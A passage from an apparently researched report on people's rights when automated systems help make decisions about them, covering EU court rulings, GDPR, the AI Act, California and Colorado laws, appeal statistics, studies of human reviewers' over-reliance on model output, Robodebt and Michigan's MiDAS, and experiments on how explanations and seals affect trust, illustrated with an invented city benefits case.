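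The case is harder when one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) concerned a woman, known as OQ, who could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its methods in broad terms and withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

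The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

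The city has a better argument than SCHUFA had, because it stops only half of the payments the model flags. But an average can conceal one officer's carelessness. Suppose several officers share the work and Marsh stopped payment on 190 of 200 flagged claims. The others would then have stopped 810 of 1,800, or 45 per cent. A court could reasonably conclude that the others make real decisions while Marsh mostly confirms the model's. Two claimants with the same score would have different rights, depending on which officer handled their claims.

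*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains the different tests California and Colorado have chosen for rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. In California, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's test is whether the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

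The table applies each test to the city's claim, ignoring for now whether the law covers cities.

| Law | Marsh looks only at the score and "rent mismatch" | An officer reads the tenancy agreement and phones the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Arguably applies | Does not apply |
| **California** | Applies | Does not apply |
| **Colorado** | Applies | Probably applies, since nobody would have checked the claim without the flag |
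| **EU AI Act, Article 86** (explained below) | Applies | Arguable |

The European and Californian tests have a sensible purpose, because a claimant needs less protection from the model when an officer has properly examined their case. But claimants cannot tell whether they have any rights without knowing what the officer did, and only the city's log shows that. The city also decides how to describe the officer's work, so a claimant who receives the first letter has no reason to suspect that the officer never opened the tenancy agreement. Colorado's test is easier for claimants to use, though they may still have to argue about how much the flag mattered.

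### Why did I get this result?

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, whether or not the organisation uses a model. The claimant could therefore obtain the landlord's figure and its date. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though for years it was unclear what this phrase required.

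The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone operator refused the contract to a customer known as CK because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and another court asked an expert what the company should have provided. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check this information, the expert said, CK would also need a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

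The Court of Justice of the EU put more emphasis on whether CK could understand the explanation. Its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as the city's second letter does with the rent of 780.

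This standard suits the claimant better than a formula would, but it makes the explanation harder to check. The expert's list would have let CK test whether the company was telling the truth, whereas a short explanation in plain language can be clear and still wrong. The city might write that the rent mismatch caused the flag when the two moves had mattered more. Someone would have to rerun the claim to find out, which the claimant cannot do.

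Organisations that refuse to give details usually cite trade secrets. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that wants to protect a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. If the company that built the city's model objected to an explanation, the city could not simply pass on the refusal. The regulator or a court would see the material, though the claimant might never see it.

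Enforcing the right can take years. CK had a final Austrian decision in her favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. A household with rent due at the end of the month cannot wait that long, so it needs the explanation in the first letter.

Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle some people to an explanation without requiring them to prove that the decision was solely automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This fits the city's arrangement much better than Article 22 does, because both the model and the officer contribute to the decision.

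The claimant has to ask for this explanation, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Claimants probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, and it does not entitle them to a different decision.

### Can I correct my data?

In Europe, the claimant can require the city to correct the landlord's figure if it is wrong. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, whether or not a machine made the decision.

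Correcting the figure does not automatically restore the payment. The city could change 700 to 780 in its records and leave the officer's decision in place until the claimant also asked for a review. The claimant should therefore ask for the correction and the review in the same letter. The city should also tell the company about the error, because a mistake in a shared register may affect other tenants of the same landlord.

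A prediction is harder to correct than a fact. The claimant can prove what they pay in rent, but a score of 0.83 is the model's estimate, and the city may have calculated it correctly from a wrong figure. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Colorado's new law lets people correct inaccurate facts used in a decision, but not opinions, predictions or scores. This is reasonable if the organisation recalculates the score after correcting the facts, since otherwise the score still reflects the old mistake.

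### Will a person look again?

Only when an organisation relies on a contract or on consent does Article 22 itself guarantee people the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. A city would more likely rely on a law that authorises automated benefit decisions, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. The claimant's right to have a decision reviewed would therefore come mainly from national benefits law, which normally provides an appeal whether a model or an officer made the first decision.

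PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a human step in. People have to claim this right themselves, so it is of little use to those who don't know about it unless the notice mentions it.

The EU may soon change Article 22, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the article into a list of conditions under which organisations may use automated decisions. PPC Land reports that the text would also let an organisation decide by automation alone even when a human could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception much wider, because a lender could automate its refusals without showing that it had no practical alternative.

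The member states preferred a smaller change. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but accepted that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, the date of its *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position. In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the changes as proposals. They would matter little to the city, because it has no contract with its claimants.

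Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. Rijo reports that since 5 February 2026, British law has permitted significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

### Can I be compensated?

Restoring the payment would not cover the interest on a loan the household took out to pay the rent. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by an organisation's breach of the regulation.

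The claimant would have to prove more than a wrong decision, because an honest mistake about eligibility does not necessarily breach data protection law. Their best argument might be that the city relied on a rent figure more than a year old, when the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They would then have to show that this figure caused their loss. The city could reply that the officer caused it by not opening the tenancy agreement. If the officer's check was only a token one and no law authorised an automated decision, the claimant could argue instead that the city had made one unlawfully.

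In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered harm, but the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. For many households, the likely compensation would be small compared with the cost of a lawyer.

A regulator's fine does not go to the people affected. Sterling reports that the Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped Uber drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The drivers filed their complaint in 2020.

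### How do California and Colorado differ?

The two American laws would give the claimant quite different answers to the same questions.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Organisations of any size, including non-profits |
| **Which systems count** | Those that make a significant decision without human involvement | Those that materially influence a consequential decision |
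| **Which decisions** | Finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare | The same areas, plus insurance, essential government services and public benefits |
| **Notice before use** | Detailed: how the system works, what part humans play, and the right to opt out | Brief; a prominent public notice is enough |
| **Explanation afterwards** | On request: how the system used the person's data, what output it gave and how the business used that output | After any adverse outcome: a plain-language description that covers the system's role |
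| **Correction** | A general right in the state's privacy law | Instructions, on request, for correcting inaccurate facts |
| **Opt-out or appeal** | The business must offer one or the other, with some exceptions | Weaker than California's, according to Zweifel-Keegan |

California's notice is more detailed, but people receive it before they know whether the decision will go against them, when few have a reason to read it carefully. Colorado requires its fuller explanation after a decision has gone against someone, and the person does not have to ask for it. Colorado's timing seems better suited to the claimant.

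California offers more to people who want to avoid the system. A business must either let them opt out and use another process, or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for systems that only assess how well someone would perform in a job or on a course, provided that the systems work and do not unlawfully discriminate. This exception could cover many hiring tools. A business can also avoid the rules altogether by involving a human who passes the three-part test. In Colorado, the duties would still apply despite that human's involvement if the system influenced the result.

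California has since added a separate law for workers, SB 947. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system, and an employer that relies primarily on one must first have a human confirm the output with other evidence. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) notes that the worker receives a notice only afterwards and cannot sue under the law.

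Colorado's SB 26-189 is narrower than SB 24-205, the 2024 law it replaced before that law took effect. The earlier law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. The replacement dropped those duties and kept mainly those owed to individuals. Someone who loses a benefit can therefore find out what part a model played in their case, but the new law does not require deployers to check beforehand whether the model's flags are far less accurate for one group than another.

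## Do appeals and human review correct wrong decisions?

How many mistakes appeals correct depends on two numbers:

*share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of those people who win*

In the invented city, the officer wrongly stopped 400 payments. If 10 per cent of those claimants appeal and 90 per cent of them win, the city restores 36 payments (400 × 0.1 × 0.9) and leaves 364 households without theirs. If nobody else appeals, the city can truthfully report that 90 per cent of appeals succeed, although appeals have corrected only 9 per cent of its mistakes. A perfect tribunal would restore four more payments, whereas doubling the number of people who appeal would restore another 36.

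### Refusals of medical care in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. Before many treatments, a doctor has to ask the insurer for approval. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5 per cent of the refusals, but insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals at least partly. These reversals numbered about 380,000, or 9 per cent of all refusals.

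This figure differs from the share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected, because many of the other refusals were presumably right. The table shows how that share changes with the number of unchallenged refusals that were wrong. It assumes that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and that every failed appeal upheld a correct refusal.

| Share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong (supposed) | Wrong refusals left standing | Share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected |
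|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180,000 | 68% |
| 13% | 470,000 | 45% |
| 30% | 1.1 million | 26% |
| 80.7%, as among those appealed | 2.9 million | 11.5% |

Some evidence for the 13 per cent row comes from a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, which found that 13 per cent of a random sample of 250 refusals from June 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. If the rate was similar among unchallenged refusals in 2024, appeals corrected a little under half of the mistakes. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is old and included refusals that patients later appealed. Some reversals also happen because the doctor supplies a missing document, so the insurer may have been right to refuse at first.

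The newest figures, for 2025, are less useful because the rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the calculation above. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The reversal rates were lower in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes), at 47 per cent, and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, at 43 per cent. One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer, which gives them a reason to review appeals carefully.

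Neither set of figures separates automated decisions from human ones. Insurers do use AI to review requests, and KFF thinks technology partly explains why the median answer takes about a day. A class action filed in 2023 alleges that nH Predict, a model UnitedHealth used to estimate how long patients need care after leaving hospital, has a 90 per cent error rate. The suit bases that figure on the share of appealed refusals that patients won. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if patients did win 90 per cent of appeals, the model's error rate is probably lower, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

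### Content decisions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave a reported post online. They can complain to the platform and also take the dispute to an independent body. People challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

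Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' official reports, covers the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 39.1 per cent of them. TikTok did so in 46.2 per cent of its 15.4 million complaints, and YouTube in 9.6 per cent of its 7 million. Independent bodies decided only 7,770 disputes, but 85.5 per cent of those went against the platform.

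That last figure looks like devastating evidence about the platforms' judgement, but much of it may come from missing paperwork. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform does not send it the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 |
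| For the user after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| For the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |

Users therefore won 88 per cent of all decisions, but only 59 per cent of those in which somebody looked at the content. The body received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about a third of those. Platforms often told it that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension.

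Winning an appeal also does not guarantee a remedy, because the independent bodies' decisions are not binding. The calculation therefore also needs the share of successful appeals that the organisation acts on. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at another such body, User Rights, report that content ended up handled as User Rights recommended almost 90 per cent of the time at TikTok, but about 13 per cent of the time at Meta's platforms. If the invented city acted on 13 per cent of the 36 appeals it lost, it would restore about five payments out of 400.

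Some complaint systems also make it hard to argue a case. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's users could not readily explain why they disagreed or supply evidence (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). For the housing claimant, this would be like an appeal form with nowhere to attach the tenancy agreement. Meta denied breaking the law but later committed to making its complaint system easily accessible, and the Commission accepted its commitments (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

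TikTok has the clearest figures on how many decisions were automated. It recorded 91 per cent of its decisions in the second half of 2025 as fully automated, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). TikTok's own summary gives a similar share, 93.8 per cent of violating content, as reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Other platforms' records are much less reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but reported making them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Until platforms fix these records and break down complaints in the same way, nobody can tell whether they reverse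 automated decisions more often than human ones.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A check before the decision does not depend on the affected person appealing. The model mistakenly flagged 1,400 eligible claims. The officer cleared 1,000 of them, compared with the 36 that appeals corrected. But the officer missed the other 400, or 29 per cent, and experiments suggest that reviewers can do much worse.

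In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

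Experience helped a lot, but even the experts usually gave the wrong grade when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

Government decisions show a similar pattern. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) asked participants to decide cases without an algorithm, with suggestions from fixed business rules, or with suggestions from machine learning. Some suggestions were wrong. Participants made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without one, and those with experience and an explainable system were better at spotting bad suggestions. Even experienced participants missed some, and Janssen and colleagues conclude that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent mistakes.

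Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a model's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could read the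 family's records.

This suggests that reviewers need information that does not come from the model. The city's officer had some, in the tenancy agreement, but stopped the payment on claim 20417 without opening it. More time probably helps too. In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people given longer to decide were less likely to stick with an incorrect AI suggestion. Another option is to make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the model's output. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an agency that chooses the system its staff prefer may choose a worse one.

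There is less direct evidence on the effect of reviewers' authority to overrule. The Allegheny staff managed with restricted authority, but a reviewer who can never change the result cannot correct a wrong decision, and one whose manager questions every override may soon stop overriding.

Most experiments also provide little evidence about what happens after months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 examined how people change as they keep using the tool. Officers may come to trust the model more, start ignoring warnings they see too often, or gradually learn when the model is reliable.

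A common study design can hide these changes. Suppose researchers show the city's officer the model's score on a random half of the claims and compare the two halves. If seeing scores has already made the officer careless, the officer will also decide the claims without a score less carefully, and the comparison will understate the damage. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving different people the tool at different times and later taking it away from some of them. Researchers could then compare a new user with someone used to the tool, and see whether people who lose the tool have also lost some of their skill.

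### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence does not support the policies' assumption that people can do this job. Requiring oversight also causes harm, because it reassures officials who might otherwise have rejected a faulty system and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

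A city council would probably refuse to let a model stop payments automatically if 70 per cent of its flags were wrong. But it might approve the same model because an officer checks every flag, without asking how many mistakes the officer catches. In a partly similar real case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though its formula was secret, partly because the judge and not the score would determine the sentence.

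Green also criticizes review on request because it leaves the person harmed by the system to notice the mistake and do the work of correcting it. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

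An imperfect reviewer can still be useful. Without the officer, the city would have wrongly stopped 1,400 payments instead of 400. This doesn't refute Green's argument, which is about whether the city should have adopted the model, not whether it should remove the officer afterwards. The harder problem is getting evidence that oversight works, which has to come from long, realistic trials. Few exist, so applying Green's rule strictly would stop many agencies from using algorithms for now. Green might think that is the right result, but it would also rule out systems that help, as the algorithms in the experiment by Janssen and colleagues did on average.

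### Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system

Two government systems show how people can win individual appeals for years while the system carries on.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It used no machine learning. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Unless they could disprove this, often with payslips from years earlier, the government demanded money back. It wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

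Some people appealed and won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. But decisions at that level were not published and did not bind the government in other cases. The government accepted these losses instead of appealing to a higher level, where a public ruling would have drawn attention to the flaw. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt before the court could rule. A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, succeeded in November 2019, when the government conceded in court that her debt was unlawful. That month it also stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

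Michigan's system, MiDAS, accused people of unemployment fraud from October 2013. The state's later review covered two groups of cases:

| How the state reached its finding of fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. Even so, a 44 per cent error rate is very poor for a human check.

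People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know they needed to. The system searched old claims and often sent questions to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. If they did not reply, it could treat them as guilty. Some first learned of the accusation when the state seized their wages or tax refund. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the state ended fully automated findings later that year. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to review the old cases, including those of people who had never appealed.

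### What many complaints show together

A tribunal hearing one appeal may blame the mistake on bad luck or a careless officer, but several hundred similar appeals can reveal a faulty rule. Suppose 30 of the city's 36 successful appeals involved an outdated rent figure from a landlord. The city could search its log for every other payment it had stopped for the same reason and reopen those claims without waiting for appeals. If it found another 200 mistakes, the number of corrected decisions would rise from 36 to 236.

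Independent bodies in the EU have begun to find patterns like this. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70 per cent of the cases it reviewed where they had left up reported hate speech, and in 65 per cent of those where they had removed posts under their restricted goods rules. Its next report found rule breaches in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 reported scams that platforms had left online, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The earlier report had only 45 reviewed cases of this kind. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such trends to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems, but give no example of a platform that has done so.

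Finding a pattern of wrong decisions requires records of what each case was about. Medicare Advantage insurers have reported their refusals only as totals for each contract, so an insurer could repeatedly and wrongly refuse one type of treatment without it showing in the figures. The agency that runs Medicare is testing reporting by type of service in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

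Complaints can also mislead the city about who is affected by its mistakes, because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose 200 of the city's 400 wrongful stops fell on each group, and 15 per cent of those affected in group A appealed but only 5 per cent in group B. The city would receive 30 appeals from group A and 10 from group B, and might conclude that most of its mistakes affected group A. To avoid this, it could recheck a random sample of the stopped payments that nobody had challenged. If those 40 appeals were the only ones, 960 stopped payments would be unchallenged and 360 of them would be wrong, so a sample of 100 should turn up about 37 mistakes.

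## Do these procedures make people trust AI decisions more?

People may be less likely to appeal a decision that seems fair to them. A claimant convinced by a courteous letter that the city handled the claim properly may never ask for a review, even if the city was wrong to stop the payment. Many experiments have tested whether explanations, human reviewers and seals of approval make automated decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy. Explanations usually do, including some that contain no information. Very few experiments have tested whether explanations help people tell a good decision from a bad one.

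### Publishing an algorithm or explaining its decision

The city could let outsiders inspect its model, or it could tell each claimant why the model flagged their claim. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared these two kinds of openness, access and explanation, in two imaginary cases. In the first, a government had refused someone a visa, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the second, officials with more discretion suspected someone of welfare fraud.

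Explanation affected trust more than access did. Openness about the algorithm also made people trust the human decision-maker somewhat more. This could mislead the city's claimants, because they can't tell from even a good explanation of the model whether the officer opened the tenancy agreement. The effects differed between the two cases, so they may not carry over to other kinds of decision.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. They confirmed that explanation increases trust, but found that access mattered too. The effects were larger where officials had more discretion. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

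The content of an explanation may not matter much. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments with a mock version of a tool that the Dutch police use to advise the public. The tool handled fraud reports, according to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the research. All participants saw the same recommendation and then chose whether to file a report.

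In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants read how the tool worked, some read the reasons for its recommendation, and some read both. Each explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, with little difference between them. In the second, with 1,005 people, adding instructions on how to get the desired result had a small further effect. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation says. But every explanation had some content, so the experiments could not show how people would respond to an empty one.

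### What does an empty reason achieve?

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) directly tested an empty reason. The study recruited 4,250 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant read about three imaginary decisions by public authorities. These concerned an asylum seeker's request to move nearer to a sister, a mother's application for bilingual daycare and a student's application for a master's course.

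Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the rest saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Each participant saw only one of five kinds of reason. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each reason added to this average, compared with giving no reason.

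| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter said | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Only that the authority could not offer a place | – | – |
| **Empty** | The authority follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| **General rule** | Places depend on capacity, distance from home and the start date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| **Counterfactual** | The rule, and that the mother could have had a place if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
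| **Causal** | The rule, and that the centres she chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Any public authority is supposed to follow the applicable regulations, so participants learned nothing from the empty reason. It still had about a quarter of the effect of a causal reason when the decision was automated, and almost half when a human made it. When a human decided on the student's application, participants thought the empty reason was fairer than the actual admissions rule and about as fair as the reasons specific to the student.

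Participants generally thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones. The gap was more than 0.47 points when the decision came with no reason, an empty reason or a general rule, but it fell to 0.21 with a counterfactual reason and 0.17 with a causal one. The gap almost disappeared for university admissions but remained noticeable for daycare. The reason given mattered more than who made the decision, since Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated decision with a causal reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason.

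The city's letter saying that a claim "did not meet our verification criteria" gives a nearly empty reason. The letter that gives both rent figures combines a causal and a counterfactual reason, so the experiment suggests that claimants would think it fairer. But participants could not check whether a reason was true, so a specific but false one might have impressed them just as much. A real claimant knows what rent they pay and could check the letter against it.

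In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi also find that explanations make algorithms more acceptable mainly by improving people's attitudes and less by changing their beliefs, though worries about privacy remained.

### A human reviewer and a hearing

The city could also reassure claimants that an officer makes the final decision. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 online workers in the United States to rate procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to schools and choosing where refugees should live. Participants did not know the outcome of any case, so they could judge only the procedure.

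| Who decides | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A human who uses an algorithm but always analyses the case too | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| A human who usually relies on an algorithm | 4.84 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 |

All four scores are above the midpoint of the scale, and the differences between them are small. People preferred the most thorough procedure partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy does not explain why they liked the algorithm least, because they thought it was about as accurate as a human working alone.

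The difference between 4.89 and 4.84 was not statistically significant, although participants had read that the official in the third row only sometimes analysed a case independently. Participants rated a weak human check about as fair as a fully human decision. This gives some support to Green's worry that human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. It also means that the city could not use the public's fairness ratings to judge whether its officers were checking properly.

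People sometimes judge algorithms to be fairer than humans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer admissions decisions than a committee. In another study, people rated algorithms and humans about equally overall, but thought algorithms were fairer when the consequences were severe.

A hearing can also make an automated decision seem fairer. In a 2022 study, Benjamin Chen and colleagues used imaginary cases about a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence. Participants thought a human judge was fairer than an algorithmic one, but they saw the algorithm as fairer when people had a right to be heard. This fits older research on procedural justice, which found that people valued having a say in what the decision-maker hears. A hearing would also help the housing claimant in practice if it led someone to read the tenancy agreement.

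### Certification labels and audit seals

Few claimants will read an audit report, but they might notice a seal on the city's letter. Evidence on whether seals increase trust is mixed. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. They found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. But in *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them.

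Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, compared certification with a stronger guarantee. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Their adviser was one of the following:

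- a program with no quality mark
- a program that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased
- a program with a proof that it would take account of their preferences
- a certified human

Participants decided how much money to give the adviser and rated how much they trusted it. The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on either. Learning afterwards whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust substantially.

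A single investment can fail through bad luck, so its result is weak evidence about an adviser, while a proof covers every customer. Participants therefore gave more weight to the weaker evidence, though they had only the researchers' word that the proof existed. Similarly, news of one wrongful eviction could reduce claimants' trust in the city more than a careful audit would increase it.

Tausch and colleagues mention that the results may conflict because labels help only when people start with little trust. The other studies suggest that the issuer's reputation also matters, so a seal from an auditor claimants have never heard of would probably do little to increase their trust.

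### Do people look for published information?

Before Britain required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, the government commissioned research on what the public wanted to know. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (BritainThinks, 2021) describes about four weeks of online tasks and group discussions with 36 people from varied backgrounds, 32 of whom finished. The sample was not representative, so the results are better evidence of how people think about the subject than of how many hold each view.

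Almost none of the participants knew that public bodies used algorithms. After discussing examples from hiring, policing and parking, they thought all the information should be available somewhere, but they did not expect to look at it unless they had a problem. They expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publication alone was unlikely to have much effect on public trust or knowledge, because few people would know to look for the information, and that letters, signs and local announcements would do more.

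Participants settled on two tiers of information. People affected by an algorithm would receive a short notice saying what it does, why the organisation uses it and where to ask questions. Everything else, including the data, the risks and the role of humans, would be available on request or on a website. Participants thought the website was enough for parking, but for hiring they wanted the notice before they decided whether to apply. They rated their trust in the hiring algorithm at only 3.9 out of 10 on average.

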